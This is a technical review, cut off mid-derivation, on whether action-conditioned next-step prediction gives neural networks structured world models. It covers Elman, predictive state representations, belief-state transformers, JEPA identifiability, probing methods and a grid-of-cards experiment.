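# Can action-conditioned next-step prediction alone produce structured world models?

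## The hypothesis and what would count as evidence

Action-conditioned next-step prediction trains a neural network to predict the next observation from past observations, past actions and the action about to happen. According to a hypothesis in machine learning and cognitive science, this training alone can give the network a structured world model, meaning an internal model whose separate parts stand for objects, places and relations and can recombine in new situations. In *Path Integration and Object-Location Binding Emerge in an Action-Conditioned Predictive Sequence Network*, Ventura, Bosch and colleagues (2026) tested this hypothesis on scenes of scattered letters and traced its origins back to 1990.

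In one training step, an agent is looking at a cup on a kitchen counter and is about to move its eyes to the left. Its predictor receives the current image, whatever it has kept from earlier images, and a copy of the command to the eye muscles (called an efference copy in neuroscience). If the agent saw a kettle to the left of the cup a moment ago, a good prediction puts the kettle in the centre of view and the cup off to the right. If the agent has never looked there, the best prediction spreads probability over the things that are often next to cups. After the eyes move and the new image arrives, training adjusts the predictor's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) so that it would have given more probability to what appeared.

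Written out, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that maximise

$$\sum_t \log p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}, a_{1:t})$$

where $o_{1:t}$ stands for the observations so far and $a_{1:t}$ for the actions so far, including the one that leads to $o_{t+1}$. The logarithm makes confident mistakes expensive. A network that gave probability 0.9 to what happened loses about 0.1, and one that gave it 0.01 loses about 4.6. Dropping the actions from the formula turns it into passive prediction. Cups, kettles and places appear nowhere in it, so if they turn up inside the network, that is because they help with the prediction.

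The observations can also be text instead of images. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) prompts a language model with the history of a text-based environment, the current observation and the action just taken, and the model has to write the next observation.

A recurrent network carries one fixed-size list of numbers, its hidden state, from step to step. At each step it computes a new hidden state from the old one and the new input, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t, a_t)$, and predicts from $h_t$. Any past information that later predictions depend on has to fit into that list. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, keeps a hidden state for every past step and can use any of them through attention. It can therefore retrieve information about the kettle from an earlier step when needed, without carrying it forward through every step in between.

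### Where the idea comes from

The early experiments did not include actions. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained a recurrent network to predict successive symbols in strings from a small artificial grammar. The network could learn to recognise the grammar perfectly, and its hidden states encoded the information about the path so far that was relevant to predicting the next symbol.

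Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, did something similar with words. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29, and each word entered the network as an arbitrary code unrelated to its meaning or grammar. After six passes through the text, Elman froze the weights, averaged the hidden states for each word and grouped the averages by similarity. Nouns separated from verbs, animate things from inanimate ones, and humans from animals. Averaging can produce such groups without any learning, since words of one class follow similar words, a point Elman credits to Tony Plate. Elman also clustered the hidden states for each occurrence separately, and every occurrence of a word fell within that word's own branch. When Elman replaced "man" in the text with a new word, "zog", its hidden states had the same position relative to the other words as those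 of "man", with no further training.

Elman's network had learned categories of words through prediction alone, but Elman was clear that nothing connected them to the world. McClelland compared the network's task to learning a language by listening to the radio. Elman suggested also placing the learner in an environment, which is roughly where the hypothesis about actions begins.

The case for actions draws heavily on O'Regan and Noë (2001), *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, which proposed that seeing consists in mastering how sensation changes with movement. For example, when the eye moves along a long straight line, the same receptors stay stimulated, even if the optic nerve is scrambled. A perceiver can therefore detect straightness from the relation between movement and sensation, however the sensation is encoded. This is a good reason to think that a predictor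 with access to its own movements could find geometry. But O'Regan and Noë support the hypothesis only in part. They denied that activity in an internal representation produces the experience of seeing, and held that the outside world serves as its own representation. They described regularities that a predictor might learn, but did not claim that learning them builds a model of the scene.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, conditioned the prediction on actions. Their recurrent network learned $P(z_{t+1} \mid a_t, z_t, h_t)$, where $z_t$ is the compressed current video-game frame, $a_t$ is the action and $h_t$ is the network's hidden state. The training data came from 10,000 runs of random play. In a car-racing game, a small controller scored 632 on average when it received only the compressed frame, and 906 when it also received the hidden state. Ha and Schmidhuber wrote that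 a second model, trained on a shooting game, had learned the game's logic, its physics and how enemies behave. However, it failed to keep track of how many monsters were in the room.

The most ambitious version comes from LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper without experiments. LeCun imagines a system that learns about the world in stages. By predicting how a scene looks from a slightly different viewpoint, it would come to represent depth, because depth is the simplest explanation of the change. Depth would make the edges of objects easy to find, and the system would learn that objects persist by seeing them vanish behind others and reappear. It would learn about gravity and momentum by predicting further ahead. Most of these stages require only video, but LeCun left open how much a machine can learn by watching, how much requires moving its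 sensors, and how much requires acting on things. He also did not think that a prediction loss alone would be enough.

### What a structured world model has to have

"World model" is a loose term, and a network can be called one for driving a car around a track. The hypothesis is testable only if the term is defined by properties that a network could lack. This report considers seven such properties.

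| Property | What it requires | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient state | The internal state predicts the future as well as the full history does | The kettle glimpsed ten looks ago still affects the prediction |
| Geometry | Relations between places have a counterpart in relations between states | A look left and an equal look right cancel out |
| Binding | Each item goes with its own place, and either one retrieves the other | The kettle belongs left of the cup, the plate by the sink |
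| One state for equivalent histories | Histories that leave the same future lead to the same state | It makes no difference in which order the agent looked at the cup and the kettle |
| Laws of motion | The state changes by the world's own rule, which holds in new conditions | A cup sliding faster than any in training still slows down correctly |
| Objects | Separate parts of the state stand for separate things, though the input is pixels | The cup can move without disturbing the kettle |
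| Correct effects of actions | Predictions follow what an action does, not what usually accompanies it | Lifting the lid of a cold pot yields no steam, even if the recorded cook only ever lifted it when the pot was boiling |

Sufficiency has an exact definition. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, call a summary $b_t$ of the sequence $X_{1:t}$ a belief state when it supports the same expectations about what comes next as the sequence itself. Whatever bounded, measurable quantity $f$ one computes from the later tokens, its expected value has to come out the same in both cases:

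$$\mathbb{E}[f(X_{t+1:T}) \mid X_{1:t}] = \mathbb{E}[f(X_{t+1:T}) \mid b_t]$$

The equation means that someone who has the summary gains nothing by also having the full record. For an agent that chooses its actions, the equation has to hold for future observations under any plan of action, because a summary that works only for the agent's usual habits would fail when they changed.

The definition is weaker than it looks, because even a verbatim transcript of everything the agent has seen and done is a belief state. The transcript has no geometry or objects in it, and two routes to the same spot give different transcripts. Most of what people want from a world model is therefore in the other rows of the table, and a network may satisfy some rows and fail others. Teoh and colleagues use Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy to illustrate the gap between predicting observations and correctly describing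 what lies behind them. It predicted the view from Earth accurately but wrongly implied that the Moon came twice as close at some times as at others.

### What "alone" rules out

The word "alone" carries most of the disagreement, because people use it to exclude different things.

"Alone" can mean that training uses no loss except the prediction error. Teoh and colleagues add a second loss that trains a transformer to predict its own next hidden state. They argue that next-token prediction does not guarantee belief states in a network that can always look up the past. *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?* (2026) compares two robot video predictors with the same architecture. Both received the robot's actions as input, but the one that also learned to generate actions predicted the outcomes of given actions better. This suggests that the plain objective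 leaves something unlearned, although the result concerns the quality of the predicted video, not the structure behind it.

LeCun proposes that the network predict a learned representation of the next observation, so that it need not model details such as the texture of a carpet or leaves in the wind. But if the network also learns the representation, it can collapse, mapping every image to the same constant, which makes the prediction error zero and the model useless. LeCun therefore adds criteria that force the representations to stay informative. *ActField* (2026) describes the current form of this approach, in which an encoder turns the image into a representation $h_t$ and a predictor computes $\hat h_{t+1} = F_\theta(h_t, a_t)$. To prevent collapse, training does not adjust the target representation to fit the prediction, a method Teoh and colleagues also use. Predicting raw pixels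 needs no such protection, but errors on the carpet then count as much as errors on a cup. Anyone who insists on "no extra loss" more or less has to accept this drawback.

"Alone" can also exclude help from the architecture. The clearest example is a slot, a part of the network's state that the designer has reserved for one object. If a network with six slots ends up representing six objects separately, that result is partly due to the design. Milder restrictions are harder to judge. For example, a recurrent network's fixed-size hidden state forces it to compress past inputs, while a transformer has no such bottleneck. Every network has some inductive bias, meaning a tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, so "alone" can reasonably require only that nobody built the structure in question into the design.

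Some systems learn perception before action-conditioned prediction. Ha and Schmidhuber first trained an image compressor to reconstruct single frames, then trained the predictor on the compressor's output instead of pixels. Later systems do the same on a larger scale. According to *EmbodiedSkills* (2026), the robot model DINO-WM learns the effects of actions on top of pretrained visual features, and V-JEPA 2 learns from video before it receives any actions. Such systems may already represent objects when action-conditioned training starts. A related issue is that the letters used by Ventura and colleagues reach the network as ready-made symbols, so it doesn't have to find them in an image.

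Finally, the training data depends on how the actions are chosen. Random play was enough for Ha and Schmidhuber's two games, but they expected harder environments to require an agent that seeks out what its model predicts badly. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) takes this approach with a robot, combining a curiosity signal from the robot's vision system with a world model so that the robot discovers movements it would otherwise miss. If an agent never looks behind a kettle, nothing in its training data requires the predictor to represent what is there. Curiosity addresses this by adding a second objective, which changes the data the agent collects but not the predictor's loss.

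If all of these exclusions apply, the hypothesis is the very strong claim that any sufficiently large network, trained on raw sensor data from whatever actions an agent happens to take, ends up with the structure. One clear counterexample would refute it. If none apply, the hypothesis is only that some combination of architecture, data and auxiliary training lets prediction produce structure, which hardly anyone disputes and a single success would establish. The interesting versions allow some kinds of help and exclude others, so a result is evidence about them only if we know which kinds the network had.

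### Three kinds of training data

Much of the best-known evidence about world models comes from networks that were not trained by action-conditioned prediction. The hypothesis concerns sequences that alternate between observations and actions, such as images and eye movements. Other experiments train a network to predict the next move in action-only sequences, such as transcripts of the board game Othello or lists of turns taken by taxis. Still others use only observations, such as text, most video, or the recorded positions of orbiting planets.

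A failure on action-only data does not directly refute the hypothesis, because the network never observes the results of the moves. If it loses track of the taxi's position, no observation corrects it, and the error increases the prediction loss only when it affects the prediction of the next turn. With an observation after every turn, the same error could immediately cause a wrong prediction. Success on such data is also indirect evidence. It shows that prediction can lead a network to track something it never observes. But the moves are given as clean symbols and usually obey exact rules, so success doesn't test perception or whether the network could predict what an action would bring into view.

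Observation-only data has a different limitation because it doesn't record the observer's movements. When the cup drifts to the right in the image, either the eyes have turned left or the cup has moved, and a passive predictor has to infer which. It may fail because it lacks information that an efference copy would have provided. It may also succeed for a reason that wouldn't carry over to action-conditioned prediction. Representing the layout of the room helps a network infer the camera's movement from the images, but a network that receives the movement as input might not need to represent the layout.

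Such experiments can still be relevant, depending on why the network succeeded or failed. If a taxi model confuses two junctions because both allow the same next turns, a network with a camera could confuse them too, provided they look alike. But the result does not transfer to a network with a camera if the taxi model fails only because it was trained without images of the streets.

The word "action" can also mislead. Teoh and colleagues use it for the next token, which updates their transformer's state and is also what the transformer has to predict. In action-conditioned prediction, the action is an input and only the observation is a target.

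### Reading the state and testing the behaviour

Researchers mostly use probes to look for structure inside a network. To test for position, they freeze the trained network, run it on many sequences, and record each hidden state $h_t$ with the agent's true position $p_t$. They then fit a simple function, often a linear one of the form $W h_t + b$, to predict $p_t$, and test it on held-out sequences. If its predictions are accurate there, the hidden state contains the position in a form that is easy to extract.

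Success in decoding position with a linear probe is weaker evidence of a structured world model than it seems. Position is the sum of past displacements, so a network that stored each displacement separately without adding them up would still pass the probe perfectly, because the probe would do the adding. More powerful probes make the problem worse. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) points out that an expressive enough probe can succeed even on representations without structure. The usual precaution is Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which the same kind of probe has to learn arbitrary labels. If it learns those equally well, we learn little about the network from its success with the real labels.

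Even a sound probe shows only that information is present in a network. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) used synthetic data to show that probes can recover a property with high accuracy even when the network's task does not require it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still urge caution about what the presence of information implies in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of networks. Negative results can also mislead, because a researcher has to decide in advance what to probe for, as Belinkov stresses in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method. A network that encodes the room in an unexpected way may therefore seem not to encode it at all.

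Researchers can test whether a network uses the information a probe finds by altering that information. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses an Othello network in which a probe can find the activity that corresponds to a black tile on square e4. A researcher can alter that activity and see whether the predicted moves change as they would on the altered board. If they do, the network was using what the probe read. Researchers can also delete the information about a property. If the network stays as accurate, it did not need that information, but *Probing the Probing Paradigm* warns that a drop in accuracy does not establish that it did.

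The other approach is to test the network on a new task without examining its internals. Ha and Schmidhuber did this with a shooting game, training controllers entirely inside the predictor as it ran on its own predictions. When they set the predictor to behave almost deterministically, its monsters stopped firing. The controller survived for 2,086 of a possible 2,100 time steps in the imagined game but only 193 in the real one, fewer than the 210 that random play lasted. With more randomness in the predictions, another controller lasted 1,092 steps in the real game, well past the 750 that count as a solution, even though it had learned from a model that miscounted the monsters. Behavioural tests can therefore expose a flaw that one-step prediction does not reveal, but a model can support success on them and still be wrong about what the game contains.

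A new task is informative to the extent that a simpler solution would fail at it. A network might have memorised only local transitions, such as that looking left from the cup brings the kettle into view. Those would be enough to predict the result of every eye movement it has already made in the kitchen. But if it had only ever moved from the kettle to the sink by way of the cup, it would have no stored answer for a direct look between them. A network that had placed all three on a common map could work one out.

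## What a perfect next-step predictor must know, and what it need not

The theoretical case for the hypothesis is strongest if we assume that training has succeeded completely, so that the network gives the exact probability of each possible next observation for every history and action. Although the network was trained only on single steps, its predictions then also determine the probability of any sequence of later observations, given the actions taken.

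Say the agent is looking at the cup and plans to look left twice. For the first look, the predictor gives the kettle a probability of 0.6 and a toaster 0.4. To reach the second step, we add the kettle to the history as if it had already appeared and ask again, and the predictor now gives the sink 0.9. With the toaster in the history instead, it gives the sink 0.2. The probability of seeing the kettle and then the sink is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The probability of seeing the sink on the second look, whatever comes first, is 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. The chain rule of probability extends this to any number of steps $k$:

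$$P(o_{t+1:t+k} \mid o_{1:t}, a_{1:t+k-1}) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(o_{t+i} \mid o_{1:t+i-1}, a_{1:t+i-1})$$

Every factor on the right is a next-step prediction. If those are exact, the left side is exact too, for any sequence of actions.

*Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) describes an infinite table with a row for every possible history and a column for every possible experiment, meaning a sequence of actions together with a sequence of results. Each cell holds the probability of getting those results if those actions are taken after that history. The paper treats this table as the system itself, not as a model of it. A perfect next-step predictor can fill in every cell, so if all next-step predictions are the same for two worlds, no experiment could tell them apart.

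The argument requires the network to predict full distributions. The 0.62 above came from weighing two possible first results, and a network that predicted only the most likely one would have continued from the kettle alone and given the sink a probability of 0.9. The network must also use the full history, and its predictions must be right for every action a plan could include, even actions that nobody took during training.

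Lastly, the recorded actions must not carry information that is missing from the network's history. If whoever chose the actions could see something the history leaves out, each recorded action is a clue to it, but a planner gets no such clue by picking the same action. For this reason, *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) conditions its probabilities on the intervention of choosing an action rather than on the observation that the action occurred.

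Real predictors are never exact, and their expected excess log loss over a sequence is the sum of the excesses at each step. An average excess of 0.01 nats per step adds up to 1 nat over a hundred steps, so the network typically assigns the actual sequence a probability about 2.7 times too low.

### State as a set of predictions

If the table contains everything observable about a system, we should be able to define the system's state from the table, without using hidden variables. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) does this for systems with actions and randomness. In the paper, a test is a sequence of actions and results, and its prediction is the probability of getting those results if one takes those actions. A predictive state representation is a list of predictions for a few selected tests, from which one can calculate the prediction for every other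 test.

Their example is a row of five positions. An action called float moves the system one position left or right at random (at either end, a move outwards leaves it where it is). An action called reset sends it to the rightmost position. The observation is 1 if the system was already at the rightmost position when reset, and 0 otherwise. An observer never sees the position directly and learns about it only by resetting.

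| Floats since the last reset | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that a reset now gives 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |
| Probability that a float and then a reset gives 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |

The next-step predictions are the same after one float as after two. Another float will certainly give 0, and a reset will give 1 with probability 0.5. But one more float leaves the probability that a reset gives 1 at 0.5 in the first situation and lowers it to 0.375 in the second, so a summary that held only the next-step predictions would confuse the two. The pair of values in the table's two rows never repeats, so these two predictions are a complete state for the system. They replace a probability distribution over five hidden positions without referring to any position.

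The example also shows why the predictor needs the complete history. If it stores only the last $k$ steps, its memory will eventually contain nothing but floats and zeros, and it can no longer determine how many floats there have been. Littman and colleagues point out that this happens for every fixed $k$.

With only two tests, the rule for updating the state after each step is nonlinear. Littman and colleagues mostly study the simpler case in which every prediction is a weighted sum of the predictions for the selected tests. They prove that if a model with $n$ hidden states can describe the system, then at most $n$ tests are enough, each no longer than $n$ steps. Their algorithm finds these tests by starting from the empty test and adding one action and result at a time. It keeps an extended test only if its success probabilities across the hidden states are not a weighted sum of those for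 the tests already kept. For the row of five positions, it finds five tests. Singh and colleagues show that some systems need only a few predictions even though no finite number of hidden states can reproduce them, so predictions are in this sense more general than hidden states.

This supports the hypothesis for the sufficient state, since action-conditioned predictions are enough to form one, but it gives much less support for the other properties. The choice of tests is usually not unique, as Singh and colleagues note, and a test need not concern a single object or place.

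### Point predictions and single frames

*One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (Wang, Cai and Hong, 2026), whose title seems to deny the chain-rule argument, studies predictors that output a single value for the next state and learn by minimising squared error. The best such predictor outputs the mean of the possible next states. Many distributions have the same mean, so squared error does not determine which is right.

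In the first experiment, a number $x$ changes by the rule $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance 1. Training recovered the coefficient as 0.9001. In the second, a point rotates about the origin of a plane by 0.4 radians per step, and the predictor receives only one of the point's two coordinates, with a little noise. One network received the current value, and another received the last eight values. The table gives the mean squared error of rollouts, in which each predictor takes its own outputs as inputs.

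| Steps ahead | Noisy number | Rotation, current value only | Rotation, last eight values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.165 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 1.813 | 0.572 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 3.007 | 1.670 | 0.024 |
| 8 | 4.298 | 2.268 | 0.030 |
| 16 | 5.100 | 0.778 | 0.056 |

For the noisy number, the error after 16 steps is five times the error after one, because new, unpredictable noise enters at every step. The error follows the sum $1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots$ and levels off near 5.26. The predictor's own mistakes don't explain this growth, since the true coefficient of 0.9 gives the same 16-step error of 5.100, and a predictor that Wang and colleagues trained on eight-step rollouts did no better, at 5.101.

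The predictor does not represent its own uncertainty. Starting from $x = 10$, it predicts 1.85 after 16 steps, but the actual outcome will typically be about 2.3 above or below that. Storing the variance of the one-step errors and adding a fresh random draw with that variance at each step of the rollout fixes this. Wang and colleagues prove that this method gives the right distribution at every horizon for a linear system with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise. One-step data is enough to learn both the predictor and the variance.

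In nonlinear systems, even the predicted mean can be wrong. Suppose the rule is $x_{t+1} = x_t^2 + \text{noise}$, where the noise has mean 0 and variance 1, and the current value is 0. The mean prediction for the next step is 0, and feeding that back in gives 0 again. But the actual next value is pure noise, whose square is 1 on average, so the true mean two steps ahead is 1. The chain rule avoids this error because it averages over all the intermediate values.

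The rotation experiment violates a different condition. A single value of one coordinate doesn't show which way a rotating point is moving. Without noise, two successive values would show the direction. The network that sees only the current value has an error of 0.778 at 16 steps, but this understates how poorly it predicts, because 16 steps is nearly one full turn and the point is almost back where it started. At eight steps its error is 2.268, compared with 0.030 for the network that sees eight values. Training the eight-value network on rollouts barely changed its error at 16 steps (0.053 instead of 0.056), so the problem here was the missing history, not the one-step loss.

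The claim in the paper's title therefore holds for point predictions and for predictors without memory. It does not contradict the chain-rule result, which assumes full distributions and full histories. The paper's theorem on linear systems is an instance of that result. The criticism still matters in practice because many current systems that predict learned representations use squared error.

### Actions that nobody took

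Coverage is the remaining condition that data can visibly violate. Suppose a room's temperature, measured as the distance from a target, follows $z_{t+1} = 0.9z_t + a_t$, and a thermostat always applies $a_t = -0.4z_t$. Each recorded value is then half the previous one. A model in which $z$ halves by itself and the heating does nothing fits these data perfectly, but it would be badly wrong as soon as somebody overrode the thermostat.

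In *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) analyse training data in which actions vary only a little. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the action once the state is known. For any small error $\delta$ on the recorded behaviour, they construct a predictor whose error is $\delta/\sigma^2$ when actions vary freely with a standard deviation of 1. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the error on new actions can be a hundred times the training error. They constructed this predictor as a bad case, and a trained network would not necessarily learn it. In their simulations, however, predictors trained with $\sigma = 0$ were accurate for the usual actions and far off for others. A planner that used these predictors to choose among action sequences ended up far from the predicted state. Training on more varied actions nearly eliminated the problem.

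### Perfect prediction without a summary

The chain rule concerns what one can compute from a perfect predictor. It doesn't determine what the predictor keeps in its internal state, which depends partly on the architecture.

If two histories lead a recurrent network to the same hidden state, all its later predictions will be the same for both. So if the network is perfect at every step, its hidden state has to be a belief state. In the row of five positions, for example, the next-step predictions are the same after one float as after two, but the hidden states must differ, because otherwise the network would make a wrong prediction after one more float.

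A transformer can look up earlier inputs, so its current final-layer vector need not contain everything that matters for the future. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves this with two sequences, ACA and BCB, which occur equally often. The second letter is always C, so the network can assign the same final-layer vector to the histories A and B. When C arrives, the network attends to the first letter, produces different vectors for AC and BC, and correctly predicts the last letter. Its predictions are perfect, even though its final-layer vector after the first letter doesn't record whether that letter was A or B, which determines the last letter.

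This theorem proves that such a network can exist, but not that training usually produces one. It also applies only to the single vector from which the network predicts. The transformer's whole memory is still a belief state, but only in the trivial sense that a transcript is one. Hu and colleagues mention a finding by Shai and colleagues that transformers do represent belief states internally, though not compactly.

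Hu and colleagues show that having the network predict several steps ahead is not enough to fix the problem if it predicts each step separately. Their example has four sequences, DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA. D means that the next two letters match, and S means that they differ. Whichever comes first, the second and third letters are each equally likely to be A or B. The first letter affects only which pairs can occur, and separate predictions do not include that information.

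Their solution adds a second encoder that reads the end of the sequence backwards. The network has to predict both the token after the beginning and the token before the end. If it does both perfectly, the vector for the beginning is a belief state, because one can generate the whole future from it, from the last token backwards.

The chain-rule argument assumes that training succeeds, but the same paper describes a task on which it fails. In the star-graph task, several paths lead away from a central node. The network receives a list of all the connections and a goal at the end of one path, and must write out the route. Only the first step is hard, because each later node has a single way forward. Ordinary next-token training quickly taught the network to follow connections, but it chose the first step at random, so with five paths it got at most about one route in five right. Hu and colleagues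 prove that what remains to be learned at that point is at least as hard as deciding whether a string of bits has an even or odd sum, which is notoriously difficult for networks trained by gradient descent. Known transformers could represent the solution, but training did not find it. The task consists of symbol sequences without actions or observations, and an agent that observed the result of each step might get more help from its data.

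Teoh and colleagues, whose extra loss on the next hidden state came up earlier, prove that this loss closes the gap left by attention. They assume that a transformer with hidden state $h_t$ meets two requirements exactly:

$$p_\theta(X_{t+1} \mid h_t) = P(X_{t+1} \mid X_{1:t})$$

$$p_\psi(h_{t+1} \mid h_t, X_{t+1}) = P(h_{t+1} \mid X_{1:t+1})$$

If a model predicts the next token perfectly, and a separate small network, $p_\psi$, can compute the next hidden state from only the current hidden state $h_t$ and the new token, then $h_t$ is a belief state.

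The proof works backwards from the end of the sequence. When only one token remains, perfect next-token prediction makes the hidden state sufficient. Suppose the hidden state at step $k+1$ is sufficient for everything after it. From the hidden state at step $k$, one can draw the next token with the correct probability, use $p_\psi$ to get the hidden state at step $k+1$, and generate the rest from there. So the hidden state at step $k$ is also sufficient, and the same argument applies to every earlier step.

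For the sequences ACA and BCB, the theorem rules out the network that gave A and B the same vector. In that network, $p_\psi$ would have to produce both the vector for AC and the vector for BC from the same inputs, the shared vector and the token C. But the vectors for AC and BC must differ because they lead to different last letters. A recurrent network meets the second requirement by construction. The proof also works for action-conditioned prediction if $p_\psi$ receives the action along with the new observation and both requirements hold for every action.

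The result requires that $p_\psi$ have no access to the history. Teoh and colleagues warn that if it could attend to all earlier hidden states, it could retrieve information from them directly, and training would no longer push the model to summarise the history. In practice neither requirement holds exactly, but experiments on text and symbols are consistent with the result. On a collection of simple children's stories, linear probes predicted words up to 20 tokens ahead better from their model's hidden states than from an ordinary transformer's. In another task, the networks had to track the combined effect of successive reorderings of five items. After training on sequences of 12, the transformers failed on sequences of 36, while $p_\psi$, run by itself as a small recurrent network, stayed above 95% accuracy. It had apparently learned an update rule that works at any length. Teoh and colleagues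 did not examine how the learned states are organised, and their theorem does not answer that question.

### Recoding the state

Suppose a network has a perfect state $s$, a rule $T$ that gives the next state from the current state and the action, and a function $g$ that gives the observation from the state. A second network could store $\varphi(s)$ instead, where $\varphi$ is any invertible function. Its update rule would convert $\varphi(s)$ back to $s$, apply $T$ and convert the result with $\varphi$. Its observation function would convert back to $s$ and apply $g$. The two networks would make the same predictions for every sequence of actions and have the same loss, so no amount of observation data could favour one over the other.

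*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) describes what can go wrong when a network mixes the positions of objects and a household robot should slide a cup to the left without disturbing a nearby knife. Suppose the cup is at position 3 and the knife is at position 1. One network stores these two numbers, and another stores their sum and difference, 4 and 2. If a controller changes only the first number in the second network, lowering the sum from 4 to 3, the cup moves to 2.5 and the knife to 0.5. Both objects move, even though the network's state was sufficient and all its predictions were right.

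This sum-and-difference mixture is arguably harmless. The cup's position is half the sum of the two stored numbers, so a linear probe can find it, and a controller that knew the encoding could move the cup alone by changing both numbers together. If the "separate parts" of a structured world model can be directions in the state as well as individual numbers, the second network has them. But $\varphi$ can also scramble the positions so thoroughly that no linear probe recovers them. A real network may well avoid such codes because they are hard to compute with, but that would be an effect of its inductive bias, not of the loss.

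Identifiability is the question of which recodings a training method rules out. Several papers from 2026 study it for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), LeCun's name for networks that predict a learned representation of the next observation. A JEPA's loss compares representations, so bending or stretching the representation can change the loss. The loss therefore constrains the representation in some ways that a loss on observations does not.

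*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) analyses passive prediction with LeJEPA, which avoids collapse by pushing the representation towards a standard Gaussian distribution. If the true state is also Gaussian, the best possible encoder recovers it up to a rotation, because nonlinear features of the state are harder to predict than linear ones. If a variable has a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next, its square has a correlation of only 0.81, and higher powers are even less correlated. An encoder that distorts the state nonlinearly therefore has a higher prediction error. Rotating the state does not increase the error, because a standard Gaussian is the same in every direction. The paper leaves the effects of actions to be learned separately.

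Zhang and colleagues add the actions. They assume that the state changes linearly, $z_{t+1} = Az_t + Ba_t + \text{noise}$, that everything is Gaussian and that each observation corresponds to exactly one state. Given the state, the actions must still vary in every direction. No part of the state may be too unpredictable compared with the rest. If 90% of the variance in the most predictable direction can be predicted one step ahead, more than 81% must be predictable in the least predictable direction. Under these assumptions, the best network recovers both the state and its response to every action, up to a single rotation. In simulations, the error changed smoothly when the predictability condition failed, so the condition is probably stricter than necessary.

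A rotation can still mix the cup with the knife. In *I Act Therefore I Am*, Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) use the actions to separate them. They prove that the network recovers each state variable individually, except for the variables' order and the scale of each. They train the network with a prediction loss and a term that favors spread-out representations. The proof requires that each observation reveals the full state, that independent noise affects each variable, and that for $d$ variables there are at least $2d + 1$ actions with sufficiently different effects. Three objects with two coordinates each therefore require at least 13 actions.

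The "sufficiently different" condition is demanding. In the Gaussian model that Liu and colleagues implement, actions must change how noisy the variables are, not just shift them. Pushing a cup by various distances with the same slight wobble would not qualify. Their model also predicts each variable separately given the previous state. By the recoding argument, their result must depend partly on this restriction, since a transition model that could represent any dependence between the variables would predict equally well using a suitable mixture of them.

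Zheng and colleagues separate the variables without using actions. They start from a representation that is already correct up to a rotation and look for the rotation in which each variable affects as few parts of the observation as possible. Mixing the cup's variable with the knife's would make both variables affect everything that either object affects, so the unmixed version is the sparsest. This works if no two variables affect exactly the same parts of the observation and effects do not cancel in special ways. The first condition is hard to meet with raw pixels, because if the cup and the knife can each appear anywhere in the image, each affects every pixel at some point, and the two sets coincide. The method leaves prediction quality unchanged, which confirms that prediction alone had not determined the right rotation.

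*Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. A model that perfectly matches the statistics of neighbouring frames recovers the state up to some invertible function. The method needs an additional objective to recover the task-relevant part of the state up to a linear map and a shift.

The results on JEPAs all assume that the current observation contains the whole state. But an agent in a kitchen sees only part of the room at a time and has to remember the rest. These theorems do not guarantee that its model will have a separate variable, or even a rotated one, for a kettle that is out of view.

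## How action inputs shape the geometry of the learned states

Trained networks often arrange places roughly as they are in the world. Recanatesi, Farrell and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Predictive learning as a network mechanism for extracting low-dimensional latent space representations*, using a world where single observations give no hint of the layout, so a network can learn it only from the moves between them. Even perfect prediction doesn't require this arrangement, because an invertible recoding could scramble the stored places without changing the network's predictions.

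### The card task

The world has 25 states on a five-by-five grid. Each state has five cards chosen at random from a deck of 40, so neighbouring states are no more likely to share cards than distant ones. The agent sees a state's cards whenever it is there. At each step it moves at random one state north, south, east or west, or stays where it is. A network with two layers of 100 units learns to predict the next cards from the current cards and the action. Each set of cards enters the network as a one-hot code, a list of zeros with a single one in it, so at the start all 25 sets are equally different from each other.

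The network can predict perfectly either by learning a table with 25 × 5 = 125 entries, each giving the next cards for one combination of cards and action, or by placing the 25 sets of cards on a grid and treating each action as a step across it. Prediction accuracy does not reveal which the network has learned, because every combination appeared many times in the data. There were a million moves, so each combination came up about 8,000 times on average, and the fifth of the data that Recanatesi and colleagues kept for validation consisted of the same 125 combinations.

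Before training, the first layer's activity for each combination of inputs showed no order when plotted along the two directions in which it varied most. After training, the points formed a grid, arranged by the position of the state the network was predicting. When the states formed a three-dimensional lattice, the activity did too.

### Why each action becomes a fixed shift

With one-hot inputs, the first layer has one list of weights for each state, $w(s)$, and one for each action, $w(a)$. It adds the two lists and a constant $b$, then squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1:

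$$x(s,a)=\tanh(w(s)+w(a)+b)$$

Take a state $s$ and its northern neighbour $s'$. The agent will see the cards of $s'$ next if it moves north from $s$, and also if it is already in $s'$ and stays there (action 0). Suppose the hidden activity is the same in both cases. Two different sums never give the same value of tanh, so the sums must be equal as well:

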